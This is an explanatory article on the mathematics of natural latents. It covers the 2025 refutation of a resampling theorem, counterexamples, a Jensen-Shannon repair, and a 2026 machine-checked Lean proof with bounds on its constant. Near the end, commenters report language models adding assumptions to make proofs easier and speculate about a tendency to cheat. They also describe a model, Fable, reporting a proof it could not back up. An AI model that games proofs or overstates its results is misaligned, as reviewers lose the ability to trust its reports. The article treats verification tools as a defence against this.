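The proof can fail because the weights a and b may both have to be zero. If the latent depends slightly on X1 as well as X2, by an amount t, the error I(Λ;X1|X2) rises from zero in proportion to t², while the other errors can fall in proportion to t. For small t, the decrease in the weighted sum is larger than the increase, however large the weight c is. A Pareto-minimal latent with one error at zero may therefore minimize the weighted sum only when c is the sole positive weight. The equation that was supposed to make the distributions of X1 equal then reduces to 0 = 0.

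In this example, the state of the mirror misses the target by less than 0.003 bits. Its largest error is 2.2 times the original 0.0094 bits, so the theorem's final bound of 9ε still holds.

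## What was the error in the 2025 proof, and how was it found?

In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the resampling theorem is false. The error is in the second step of its proof, which replaces KL divergence with twice the squared Hellinger distance.

Harwood and Gillen found the error while working through the published proof in the hope of improving its factor of nine. They had planned to attempt the $500 bounty as a project at Dovetail, a research group on the mathematics of agency, partly to get practice with the proofs, but Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty just before they began. They found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it. On 31 October, David Lorell wrote in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) that the authors had learned of the flaw about two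 weeks earlier. They learned of it roughly eight weeks after publishing the theorem.

### Why the second-order step fails

Step 1 of the proof shrinks all the errors by a factor p by replacing Λ with a constant most of the time. Step 2 then uses the approximation D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ(√P − √Q)². The justification given is that small errors force √P and √Q close together, which is true but not sufficient. The approximation comes from expanding the logarithm of Q/P around 1, so it is accurate only if Q/P is close to 1 for the outcomes that contribute to the error, and Step 1 leaves that ratio unchanged.

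Two outcomes are enough to see the problem. Let P(0) = z and Q(0) = 0.01z, with outcome 1 taking the rest of the probability. For small z, using natural logarithms,

D(P‖Q) ≈ z ln 100 − 0.99z ≈ 3.62z

2 Σ(√P − √Q)² ≈ 2(√z − 0.1√z)² = 1.62z.

Both quantities go to zero as z does, but the first is about 2.23 times the second however small z is. The approximation worked for a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time because the probabilities were large and nearly equal.

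Step 1 has the same effect as shrinking z. It multiplies the probability of every original value of the latent by p under both distributions. KL divergence and squared Hellinger distance are therefore both multiplied by exactly p, and the relative error of the second-order formula is the same when p is one in a million as when p is 1. Step 1 is algebraically correct, and a bound that held for all sufficiently small errors would hold for all errors. But the step makes the problem no easier, because the small errors include a scaled-down copy of every large one.

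If Q(0) is 10⁻⁹⁰z, the KL divergence is about 206z, while the second-order formula gives 2z. A larger constant would not fix this, because the gap grows without limit as Q(0) shrinks. KL divergence is never less than squared Hellinger distance, so the proof can safely go from small KL divergences to small Hellinger distances and use the triangle inequality there, but it cannot convert the result back into a bound on KL divergence.

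In a comment under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen explained the fault using the third-order term of the expansion, which Wentworth and Lorell had dropped. That term is negligible if √P stays fixed while √P − √Q shrinks, but here they shrink together. Wentworth first thought this might not be fatal, because P multiplies the whole expansion, so the third-order term still goes to zero. It does, but no faster than the terms the proof keeps. In the two-outcome case, the third-order term is about 0.49z, and the dropped terms total about 2.00z, more than the 1.62z that remains. Wentworth accepted in the next update that the approximation needs Q/P ≈ 1 and that the scaling step does not provide it.

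### A counterexample to the theorem

Gillen and Harwood found a counterexample to the theorem, which led them to the faulty step in the proof. In the counterexample, the resampled error is more than 10 times the larger of the two original redundancy errors. The theorem allows at most 9 times, so the theorem itself is false.

Wentworth and Lorell changed the numbers in the code for this example and found much larger violations. The code has five parameters, which fill the eight cells of a table for three binary variables. The following arrangement reproduces the limit that Wentworth reported:

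| X1, X2 | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | a | a |
| 1, 1 | d | c |
| 1, 0 | rb | b |
| 0, 1 | c | c |

Their values were a = 1/4, b = 10⁻⁹⁰, c = 10⁻⁹¹ and r = 20,000,000, which leaves about 1/2 for d.

The example includes the cells with b and c alone because the theorem assumes that every combination is possible. Without them, X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy of it, except that with a small probability t, X1 is 1 and X2 is 0. Λ is a coin toss when X1 is 0, and is always 0 when X1 is 1.

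Λ depends only on X1, so I(Λ;X2|X1) is zero. The other redundancy error, I(Λ;X1|X2), comes from the misreadings, where someone who sees only that X2 is 0 expects Λ to be a coin toss, but Λ is certain to be 0. Each misreading contributes about 1 bit and happens with probability t, so the error is about t bits.

Now resample the latent from X2. Λ′ is a coin toss whenever X2 is 0, and this includes the misreadings. Half of the misreadings now produce Λ′ = 1, an outcome to which someone who knows only that X1 is 1 gives a probability of t. Each such outcome costs about log(1/t) bits, and the resampled error is

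I(Λ′;X2|X1) = ½ (h(t) − 2t) ≈ (t/2) log(1/t),

where h(t) is the entropy of an event with probability t.

| Probability of a misreading, t | Original error (bits) | Resampled error (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0010 | 0.0047 | 4.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 14.7 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 149 |

The ratio exceeds 9 when t falls below about three in a million, and it has no upper limit. A looser bound of nε would fail at t = 2^−(2n+1). Restoring the missing cells does not help, because their probabilities can be too small to make a noticeable difference.

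With Wentworth and Lorell's values, the ratio in the full table is about 137. If r stays fixed while b and c shrink further, with b always ten times c, the ratio climbs toward

5(r + 1)/11,

which is about 9 million for their r. Since r can be any size, this limit also rules out every constant.

A commenter on Lorell's post of 31 October explained how KL divergence allows this. The theorem's assumptions bound an average taken under the original distribution, where a misreading together with Λ = 1 has almost no weight. Its conclusion concerns an average under the resampled distribution, where the same combination has probability t/2, so a tight bound on the first average constrains the second very little.

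The resampled error in the table is tiny in absolute terms, but errors add up across independent copies of the example. With t = 10⁻⁹⁰, 10⁸⁸ copies have a total original error of 0.01 bits and a total resampled error of about 1.5 bits. As t shrinks and copies are added to keep the original error at 0.01 bits, the resampled error grows without limit. This also rules out bounds that are not proportional to ε, such as a multiple of √ε. A valid bound would have to depend on something besides ε, such as the number of values the observables can take.

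### Adding the mediation error

The larger proof applies the resampling theorem only to natural latents, and the Λ in this counterexample is not one. When Λ is 0, the fair bit may be either 0 or 1, and X2 nearly always matches it. The mediation error is therefore about 0.69 bits, far larger than either redundancy error. Resampling might still have been safe for latents that also satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell's search in August had suggested this, because the resampled error never much exceeded the sum of all three original errors.

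Gillen and Harwood's notebook also had an example for this case, with a ratio of 9.77. Someone in the thread tried the same parameters and got only about 3.4. The explanation was that 9.77 is the ratio of the resampled error to the largest of the three original errors, while 3.39 is its ratio to their sum. Both ratios were well above what the August search had suggested. Another reply gave an example, worked out the night before, in which the ratio goes to infinity.

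A fire alarm gives a simple example. On any given day, there is a fire with probability t and a false alarm with probability t, and the alarm never misses a fire. Let X1 record whether there is a fire and X2 whether the alarm sounds, and let Λ be X1. The mediation error and I(Λ;X2|X1) are both zero. When the alarm sounds, a fire and a false alarm are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about X1. The alarm sounds with probability 2t, so the only nonzero error is I(Λ;X1|X2) = 2t bits.

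Resampling from the alarm makes Λ′ a coin toss every time the alarm sounds. On half of the false alarms Λ′ indicates a fire, which someone who knows there is no fire would have thought almost impossible. The resampled redundancy error is about

(t/2) (log(1/t) + 0.44).

The new mediation error is exactly the same, because X1 and Λ′ are now two independent guesses from the alarm with the same probabilities. At t = 10⁻¹², both errors are about 10 times the original, and this ratio again grows without limit as t shrinks.

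Resampling from X1 instead would have left this latent unchanged. But choosing the better observable does not fix the theorem, because adding a second, independent fire alarm with the roles of X1 and X2 swapped makes resampling from either one fail.

### Why both teams distrusted their numbers

Before publication, Wentworth and Lorell's numerical search had suggested a limit of about 8ε, just below the 9ε in their theorem. In the worst cases it found, one of the original errors was 5 to 10 times the other, so they expected the true limit to be nearer 4ε.

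The misreading example shows how a search could give that impression. One of its errors is zero, and its ratio is 4.7 when the rare event has a probability of one in a thousand. Making the event ten times rarer raises the ratio by only about 1.7. If a search mostly tries distributions without extremely rare events, the ratio will appear to level off, even though it keeps growing as the event gets rarer.

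Both teams ran into the extreme cases and took them for rounding error. Wentworth wrote that he and Lorell had also found numerical counterexamples, in which nearly all the probability was on one outcome, and had dismissed them. One of the pair from Dovetail was "totally convinced it was a numerical error" and spent a full day trying to trace it in the code. The Dovetail pair had already checked the proof carefully and trusted every step. They were running the numbers only to see whether a tighter bound looked plausible before trying to prove one.

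It was reasonable to suspect rounding. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computer stores 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ as exactly 1, and the errors being calculated are small differences between much larger terms. Gillen and Harwood switched to sympy, a Python library that can work with exact expressions and as many digits as needed, and the violation remained. Sympy also had a bug that occasionally dropped precision without warning, and they later moved to Mathematica. The refutation does not depend on either program, since anyone can work out the fire alarm example by hand.

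In August, Gillen had suspected step 1, which was close to the problem. Step 1 is valid, but because of its scaling, the errors can be arbitrarily small even when Q/P is not close to 1, and step 2 requires Q/P to be close to 1.

### The authors' response

Wentworth set aside the day to check the claim and posted updates under Gillen's comment. The first two dealt with whether the counterexample was real and why the expansion failed, and the third gave the limit for the five-parameter family. By the fourth, Wentworth and Lorell were looking for a counterexample simple enough to show what was going wrong, and reconsidering whether KL divergence was the right measure of error. They now thought it more than 80% likely that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

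Wentworth and Lorell's first idea for a new measure was to average out the latent before comparing distributions, so that only predictions about the observables would count. A reply in the thread asked whether this would make the redundancy conditions trivial. It would, because averaging P(X) P(Λ|X2) over Λ always gives P(X), so every latent would have zero redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this form did not work for redundancy.

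Another reader worried that a latent could have a large mediation error for each of its values but a small one on average. In an extreme case, the latent records whether two independent coin tosses match. The tosses share 1 bit once the latent is known, but the averaged measure gives an error of zero. In the thread, Gillen and Harwood's side doubted that a new measure was necessary. The later updates turned to repairs.

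### What the counterexamples refuted

The counterexamples refute the claim that resampling from one observable preserves redundancy up to a constant factor. They do not affect the central theorem's resampling, which conditions on both observables and so adds no error.

The error left the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem without a proof, because all its error bounds came from the resampling stage. Wentworth and Lorell added a note at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* saying that a step was invalid and that they could not repair it. The failure of one construction does not disprove the theorem, which claims only that some good deterministic latent exists. In the fire-alarm example, resampling produces a bad latent, but the original Λ would have served because it is already deterministic. X1 determines it exactly, and the alarm leaves only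 2t bits of uncertainty about it.

Gillen and Harwood also looked for counterexamples to the existence claim. In the thread, one of them described a week of partly manual searching in which the best deterministic latent's error was always within a factor of two of the best stochastic latent's. Harwood later reported a similar pattern in plots for a family of distributions with varying correlation. They expected someone to repair the theorem. However, a numerical search had just suggested a limit for the resampling theorem that did not exist, so the factor of two was encouraging but did not prove the claim.

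## What was saved between October 2025 and mid-2026?

After the refutation, the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem was again a conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell soon proved two results close to the failed resampling theorem. One keeps KL divergence but bounds a different quantity, and the other bounds the original quantity under a different measure of error. Gillen and Harwood nearly proved the conjecture itself for the case of two fair bits.

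### Imposing both redundancy conditions in turn

Imposing a diagram on a distribution P means replacing P with the factored distribution that the diagram prescribes. In the updates under Gillen's comment, Wentworth and Lorell asked whether a P that nearly satisfies each of two diagrams is also close to the distribution produced by imposing one diagram and then the other. They called this property chainability.

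For the two redundancy conditions, with X again standing for the pair (X1,X2), the distributions are

Q1 = P(X) P(Λ|X1)

Q2 = P(X) P(Λ|X2)

R = P(X) Σ P(x2|X1) P(Λ|x2), summed over x2.

Q1 and Q2 each impose one condition on P. R is the result of imposing the condition for X2 first and then the condition for X1. The chaining theorem is

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q1) + D(P‖Q2) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2).

Wentworth and Lorell arrived at the proof after an evening's exchange with a language model. It has two steps.

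1. *D(Q1‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q2).* Given X1, Q1 and R assign Λ the probabilities Σ P(x2|X1) P(Λ|X1,x2) and Σ P(x2|X1) P(Λ|x2). These are averages, with the same weights, of the two distributions that D(P‖Q2) compares. The log-sum inequality states that Σ a log(a/b) ≥ (Σa) log(Σa/Σb) for non-negative numbers, so averaging in this way cannot increase the divergence.

2. *D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q1) + D(Q1‖R).* The logarithm of P/R is the logarithm of P/Q1 plus the logarithm of Q1/R. The second of these depends only on X1 and Λ, and P and Q1 give that pair the same joint distribution. Its average is therefore the same under P as under Q1.

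Substituting the first line into the second gives the theorem. Wentworth had expected to need a true distance equal to KL divergence at P, so that the triangle inequality would apply. The proof uses the exact identity in step 2 instead.

The chaining theorem looks very similar to the refuted one. Resampling the latent from X2 produces the distribution Q2, whose remaining redundancy error is D(Q2‖R). The chaining theorem bounds D(P‖R), which also compares against R but averages under P instead of Q2. The difference is large in the previous section's misreading example, where X2 misreports X1 with a small probability t and the original redundancy errors add up to about t bits. D(P‖R) is about 0.72t bits, within the bound, while D(Q2‖R) is about (t/2) log(1/t) bits, which exceeds any fixed multiple of t once t is small enough. The excess comes from outcomes that have probability t/2 under Q2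 and zero under P.

So the theorem is about how well R approximates the original model, and it does not bound the errors of a resampled latent. Wentworth and Lorell hoped it would supply most of what they needed to rescue the larger proof, but did not find a way to use it for that.

### How far chaining extends

The first pair of conditions they had considered was one redundancy condition followed by mediation. A quick numerical test suggested that the errors simply add up there too. They do, by a similar argument. Imposing mediation on Q2 gives the distribution M2 = P(Λ) P(X2|Λ) Q2(X1|Λ), and

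D(P‖M2) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + D( P(X1,Λ) ‖ Q2(X1,Λ) ).

The last term compares P and Q2 on two of the three variables. Leaving out a variable cannot increase KL divergence, so this term is at most D(P‖Q2).

Lorell numerically refuted the broadest form of the conjecture, which covered arbitrary diagrams. It can fail, for example, when A, B and C are all copies of one fair bit. The diagram B ← A → C then holds exactly. A second diagram, with B → C and A unconnected, has an error of 1 bit because A is independent of B and C in that diagram. Imposing the second diagram and then the first gives three independent bits. This distribution diverges from P by 2 bits, although the two errors add up to only 1 bit. With k copies around A instead of two, the final divergence is k bits and the errors still add up to 1 bit.

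So no single constant works for all diagrams. For diagrams over m variables, the second diagram's error is at most m times the first's, because each of the m conditional probabilities in the second factorization adds at most the first diagram's error.

### Resampling under the Jensen-Shannon divergence

On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a theorem that does bound the errors of a resampled latent. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* replaces KL divergence with a measure that compares each of two distributions, U and V, with their average N = (U + V)/2:

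JS(U,V) = ½ D(U‖N) + ½ D(V‖N).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two distributions, U and V, then draws one outcome from the chosen one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the information the outcome gives about the coin toss. It is 0 when U and V are identical and 1 bit when they never produce the same outcome. It is symmetric, and its square root, which Lorell writes as δ, is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

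Let ε1, ε2 and εmed be the errors of the original latent under this measure, that is, the Jensen-Shannon divergences from P to Q1, to Q2 and to the mediation factorization M. Lorell resamples from X1. For a draw from X2, as in the August theorem, the same argument gives these errors for the new latent:

- redundancy, X1 → X2 → Λ′: 0
- redundancy, X2 → X1 → Λ′: at most (√ε1 + 2√ε2)²
- mediation: at most (2√ε2 + √εmed)².

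The proof bounds each error by adding distances along a path. The second redundancy error is the squared distance from Q2 to R, and the path goes through P and Q1. The distance from Q2 to P is √ε2, and the distance from P to Q1 is √ε1. The distance from Q1 to R is at most √ε2 by the averaging argument of the chaining theorem, which also applies to the Jensen-Shannon divergence because that divergence is convex too. For mediation, the path goes from Q2 to P to M to M2. The last step is again at most √ε2, because M and M2 differ only in how X1 depends on the latent.

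If all the original errors are at most ε, each bound comes to 9ε, the same figure as in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The figures match because the refuted proof used the same three steps. Its mistake was in converting between KL divergence and a distance, which this proof does not need to do. Lorell also gives a simpler bound of 5(ε1 + ε2 + εmed) on every error. The theorem holds for any distribution, whereas the August version required every combination of values to be possible.

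In the misreading example, the original error is about 0.31t bits by the new measure, and the resampled error is about 0.56t bits. The ratio between them is 1.8 however small t is. Under KL divergence, the ratio has no upper limit.

Lorell tested the bounds on systems of three binary variables, using random sampling and a targeted search for violations, and found none. A reader who remembered the October counterexamples had a language model write another search, which also found none. Searches had been misleading before, but this time there was also a short proof that uses no approximations.

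### What is lost by leaving KL divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is never more than half the KL divergence. Any latent with small KL errors therefore meets the assumptions of Lorell's theorem, but the conclusion is weaker than the one Wentworth and Lorell wanted. KL divergence measures the average number of extra bits needed to compress or predict data using the wrong distribution. A rare outcome can require hundreds of extra bits if the wrong distribution gives it almost no probability, but it barely changes the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

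For the 10⁸⁸ copies of the misreading example in the previous section, the resampled redundancy error is about 1.5 bits by KL divergence but at most 0.006 bits by the new measure. Nearly all of the 1.5 bits comes from an outcome that has about a 1 in 200 chance of occurring and adds a penalty of about 300 bits when it does. Whether this error should count as large depends on what the latent is for. The error matters to an agent that has to encode or bet on the data, but hardly matters to one that only wants to tell the two distributions apart from a single sample.

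The change would also affect the rest of the theory, because the proofs of the central theorem and the diagram rules depend on the chain rule, which the Jensen-Shannon divergence lacks. Lorell's theorem also repairs only the resampling stage of the larger proof. The Pareto stage after it still used KL errors and had its own gap.

Lorell described the new measure as "somewhat ad-hoc by comparison" and left open whether to adopt it throughout. One reader argued that KL divergence is supposed to be asymmetric, because it measures how much is lost by using a false distribution in place of a true one, and that anyone who wants it to be symmetric is probably using the wrong measure. Another asked what "true" could mean when the probabilities are only an agent's beliefs. A third defended KL divergence for natural latents in particular, since the theory is about concepts that different minds converge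 on, and minds should prefer models that compress and predict well.

### Three deterministic latents that always exist

Gillen and Harwood kept KL divergence and tried to prove the conjecture another way. They first looked for deterministic latents that exist for every pair of observables. Their *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026) describes three, each with only one nonzero error.

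| Latent | Mediation, I(X1;X2\|Λ) | Redundancy, H(Λ\|X1) | Redundancy, H(Λ\|X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | I(X1;X2) | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | H(X1\|X2) |
| A copy of X2 | 0 | H(X2\|X1) | 0 |

Choosing the best of them gives a deterministic natural latent whose total error is at most

min[ I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) ].

A copy does well when the observables nearly determine each other, and a constant does well when they are nearly independent.

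They also considered latents that are some other function of the two observables together. The redundancy errors of any such latent are at most H(X2|X1) and H(X1|X2), because someone who knows X1 can be no more uncertain about the latent than about X2, and vice versa. The post's further claim that the mediation error is at most I(X1;X2) is incorrect. If the latent records whether two independent coin tosses match, I(X1;X2) is zero but the mediation error is positive. Nothing else in the post depends on this claim.

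### Two fair bits

The general result bounds how good a deterministic latent can be, but the conjecture is about how it compares with the best stochastic one. Harwood and Gillen made that comparison for two fair bits that disagree with probability q, scoring each latent by the sum of its three errors.

For small q, the best stochastic latent they found follows a simple pattern. When the two bits agree, Λ usually takes their common value, and when they disagree, Λ is the result of a fair coin toss. The only thing left to choose is how often Λ matches the bits when they agree. Working out the best choice for several values of q gives these totals in bits:

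| Chance that the bits disagree | Best deterministic latent | Best stochastic latent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 (a copy) | 0.198 | 1.44 |
| 11% | 0.500 (a copy or a constant) | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| 15% | 0.390 (a constant) | 0.281 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.278 (a constant) | 0.252 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 0.189 (a constant) | 0.189 | 1.00 |

The ratio peaks at 1.81792, very close to the point where a copy and a constant are equally good. At that point, the best stochastic latent matches the bits about 95% of the time when they agree. Its mediation error is about 0.07 bits and its redundancy errors are about 0.10 bits each, whereas either deterministic latent has a single error of half a bit. Once the bits disagree at least a quarter of the time, the constant is the best latent, stochastic or deterministic.

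Harwood and Gillen call this "(almost) a proof" of the conjecture for fair bits. They used an optimizer to find the best latents, identified the pattern in the results, and had Mathematica solve for the remaining parameter, which is a root of a degree-six polynomial. They then showed that any small change to this latent increases the total error, so it is a local minimum. They did not rule out that a quite different latent does better. If one does, the true ratio could be higher than 1.82.

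The ratio of about 2.5 from the bounty discussion, also for two fair bits, is compatible with this result because it compares each latent's largest error instead of the sum of its errors. That ratio comes from a deterministic latent that is 1 when both observables are 1. Its redundancy error is split into two equal parts, which halves its largest error, but its total error is slightly larger than that of a copy. A bound on the sums still implies a bound on the largest errors, with a constant up to three times larger.

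### Searches beyond fair bits

For biased bits, the general bound is looser, but Harwood and Gillen found no ratio above 1.82. They then searched observables with three values each. One program varied the distribution of the observables, and a second searched for the best stochastic and deterministic latents for each distribution. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79, except for a few higher ones where the second program had got stuck on a suboptimal latent.

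They searched for counterexamples by hand and with tens of hours of automated searches, and took the results as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture. They also cited the exact case, where the conjecture is true, and Lorell's work with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. But the optimizer got stuck much more often as the number of values grew, so a counterexample that needed large observables would have been the hardest to find.

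Lorell's own tests in 2026 put the empirical constant at about 1.838, roughly what Harwood and Gillen had found. Lorell (2026), *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, reports this result and announces the eventual proof. A reader soon proved in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step, that the true constant is at least 1.948. A modest constant does exist for the cases the searches covered, but those cases again didn't include the worst one.

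### Attempts at a general proof

Harwood and Gillen planned to prove the general case by showing that every stochastic latent has a total error of at least 1/n times min[ I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) ]. One of the three simple latents would then always be within a factor of n of the best stochastic one. They assumed that some latent had a total error below this bound and tried to derive a contradiction from the three error conditions, but did not succeed.

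A commenter showed that no such limit can hold in general, using the pair of strings from the first section, which have a common first half and unrelated second halves. With 2k bits in each string, the common half is an exact natural latent, but all three quantities in the minimum are k bits. Harwood and Gillen accepted the objection. A general proof therefore has to consider latents that copy only part of an observable. The counterexample does not refute the conjecture, because the common half is already deterministic. The problem does not arise for single bits, which have no parts to share. An exact natural latent exists for them only if they determine each other or are independent, and the minimum is zero in both cases.

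Another attempt used the fact that a stochastic latent can often be written as a random mixture of deterministic ones. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's redundancy errors are at most the average of the deterministic latents' errors. Proving the conjecture this way also requires a limit on how far below that average the mixture's errors can fall. Harwood and Gillen tried "reverse Jensen" inequalities, which provide such limits, but the resulting ratio had no upper bound. The method also did not cover mediation.

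Another contributor to LessWrong worked out what a deterministic replacement Λ′ would have to preserve. Suppose that Λ′ is a function of the data and carries exactly as much information as Λ about X1, about X2 and about the pair. Its mediation error is then the same as before, because that error depends only on these three amounts and on the distribution of the data. For redundancy,

H(Λ′|X1) = H(Λ′) − I(Λ′;X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(Λ;X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1),

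so each deterministic redundancy error equals the original stochastic one. The contributor bounded it less tightly, by 2ε, after splitting the information into shared, unique and joint parts. To find such a latent, the suggestion was to fix the entropy of Λ′ at I(Λ;X1,X2) and then maximize I(Λ′;X1) + I(Λ′;X2). For a deterministic latent of given entropy, this minimizes both the mediation error and the sum of the redundancy errors.

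A deterministic latent cannot always carry exactly the same amounts of information as a stochastic one. For the bits that disagree 11% of the time, the best stochastic latent in the table carries about 0.53 bits about each observable and 0.64 about the pair. A deterministic latent with the same amounts would have a total error of 0.275 bits, but the smallest total error possible for a deterministic latent is 0.5. The construction therefore does not show that some function of the data always comes close enough, which is the main difficulty.

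In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen had no good leads for a general proof, though they still thought the conjecture was true. They suggested the conjecture as a test case for automated theorem provers, which they thought might solve it within a year or two. Lorell's machine-checked proof, written with language models, followed in August.

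## What does the machine-checked proof of August 2026 establish?

On 11 August 2026, almost a year after the failed proof, Lorell announced a new proof of the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem. Lorell had spent about a month trying different ways of using language models to find a proof and write it in Lean. The new proof does not repair the old argument. The warning at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* remains and now mentions the new proof.

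### The theorem

There is a constant C such that, for any joint distribution of two observables with finitely many values, some function Δ of the observables satisfies

I(X1;X2|Δ) + H(Δ|X1) + H(Δ|X2) ≤ C · [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) ]

for every latent Λ. The left side adds up the deterministic errors of Δ, and the bracket adds up the stochastic errors of Λ. Lorell's proof gives C = 1771.

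With a constant that large, the theorem is of little use in most examples. In the example of the foggy mirror and the goose pimples, temperature's stochastic errors total 0.0188 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 33 bits. But a latent that never varies always has a total error of I(X1;X2), which is only 0.979 bits here. The bound is therefore informative only when the stochastic errors total less than I(X1;X2)/C. Two binary observables share at most 1 bit, so for the bound to be informative, their stochastic errors must total less than 0.0006 bits.

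More importantly, C is the same for every distribution, no matter how many values the observables have or how rare some of those values are. The resampling theorem failed because its ratio grew without limit as events became rarer.

### Comparison with the 2025 claim

The withdrawn proof had a constant of 9, but it compared each deterministic error with the largest stochastic error, whereas the new theorem compares the total deterministic error with the total stochastic error. If all three stochastic errors are at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so the new theorem limits each deterministic error to 3 × 1771ε, or 5313ε. The old claim was a limit of 9ε for two of the deterministic errors and zero for the third.

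Lorell describes the new statement's form as stronger than the original target. It covers every finite distribution, while the 2025 proof assumed that every combination of values was possible, which excluded tables with separate blocks, where the exact theory applies. It also gives a single function Δ that works against every Λ, but this adds little, because a finite table has only finitely many different functions and one can always pick the best.

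The 2025 proof produced a latent that X2 alone determines exactly, but the new theorem does not guarantee one. The fire alarm example from two sections ago shows that no such latent need exist within the stated error bound. In that example, the fire, X1, is a natural latent with a total error of 2t bits, where t is the probability of a fire. Apart from renaming, the only functions of X2 are the alarm and a constant. At t = 10⁻¹², each has a total error of about 40t bits, all of it in one condition. That is about 20 times the original error, while the stated bound is 9 times. The example's only impossible combination is a fire without an alarm, and giving it a tiny probability barely changes these figures.

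Using X1 instead would work here. If we add a second, independent alarm with the roles swapped, neither observable is good enough alone, but the pair of fires, one from each observable, has a total error of only 4t bits. The new theorem covers this case because its Δ can depend on both observables.

### What Lean verifies

A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement and a proof. If Lean's kernel, a small trusted program that checks proofs, accepts the proof, then the statement follows from the definitions and Lean's axioms. Nobody has to follow the argument to confirm this, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

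A Lean file can look complete when it is not, because Lean accepts "sorry" in place of a missing proof and allows extra axioms to be declared. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes both. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms that such a list may contain. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a stricter tool, Comparator, for them.

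Comparator checks a solution file from one party against a "challenge" file, in which someone trustworthy has written the statement without a proof. According to the tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, a successful run guarantees that the solution proves the same statement, uses only the permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's checks. The tool builds the solution in an isolated environment so that the solution's code cannot tamper with the challenge. Users still have to trust the isolation, the kernel and Lean's logic, though adding a second, independently written kernel can reduce their reliance on any one kernel.

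No tool can check whether the challenge states what its author intended. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) says that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

Lorell's theorem uses one constant C for all distributions. A small change in wording could have let C depend on the distribution, which would have made the theorem nearly worthless. That version is easy to prove, because if the best stochastic latent has no error, the block label has none either, and otherwise C can be the ratio of the two best totals.

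Readers also need to check the definitions. Lean's standard mathematical library sets log 0 and division by zero to 0, so a KL divergence written as a plain sum can come out finite when it should be infinite. That convention is harmless for the errors in this theorem, because their factored distributions all give positive probability to every outcome that can occur.

### Who checked the statement

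The most convincing check came from a commenter who had written a Lean version of the same conjecture before Lorell's announcement, independently and without AI. The commenter has since proved that version using Lorell's files and a small amount of code to bridge the two sets of definitions, and the proof passed Comparator. Lorell's theorem is therefore at least strong enough to imply the commenter's version, and a mistake in how the conjecture was stated in Lean would have had to get past both authors. The commenter concluded that checking the result this way requires no trust in any AI output.

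Another reader examined the main statement and the custom definitions it relies on, and thought they expressed the conjecture correctly. The reader wrote that, given this, one needs to trust only the kernel.

A third reader had a team of language models, Sol and Opus, look for exploits in the proof and compare the statement with the intended theorem. They found no problem, but this is weaker evidence because models may share blind spots. One participant suggested that a model reading AI-written text might also pick up the tendencies of the model that wrote it, including a tendency to cheat. The independent commenter had seen models add assumptions to make a proof easier, a fault that a reviewer would have to catch.

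Another reader's experience shows how important the kernel's check was. This reader spent around two weeks prompting Fable, an Anthropic model, to prove the conjecture. Fable reported a similar result with a large constant, but the reader did not trust it and asked for a Lean version. Over the next week, the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the reader gave up, unable to tell how much of the argument was real.

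### How large is the constant?

Lorell expected the best possible C to be between 2 and 5, and made lowering C the first priority. Readers then worked on both upper and lower bounds for the best possible C, mostly with the help of language models.

| Figure for C | Basis |
|---|---|
| At most 1771 | Lorell's Lean proof |
| At most 698, then 517, then 96 | Further Lean proofs by readers |
| Below 7 | A Lean proof that combines and rewrites the earlier work |
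| About 1.838 | The worst ratio in Lorell's numerical tests |
| At least 1.948 | A reader's Lean proof |
| Above 2 | A computer proof outside Lean |

The best constant is therefore between 2 and 7. Alexis Olson, a LessWrong contributor, published the proof of the upper limit, which draws on work by Lorell and two others.

The proof of the lower bound uses one explicit distribution, built on 30 points of a circle. It calculates the distribution's errors with exact fractions and with interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed upper and lower bounds on every number. Before that, the record was 1.96, and one participant had wondered whether the answer was exactly 2.

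Olson proved, both in Lean and in an ordinary written proof, that the ratio is at most 2 when both observables are binary. A distribution with a ratio above 2 must therefore have an observable with at least three values. This helps explain why Harwood and Gillen's searches, which covered observables with two or three values, found no ratio above 1.82.

A constant below 7 makes the theorem usable in the mirror example. The theorem now guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.13 bits. The best such latent, the state of either observable, has a total error of 0.0208 bits.

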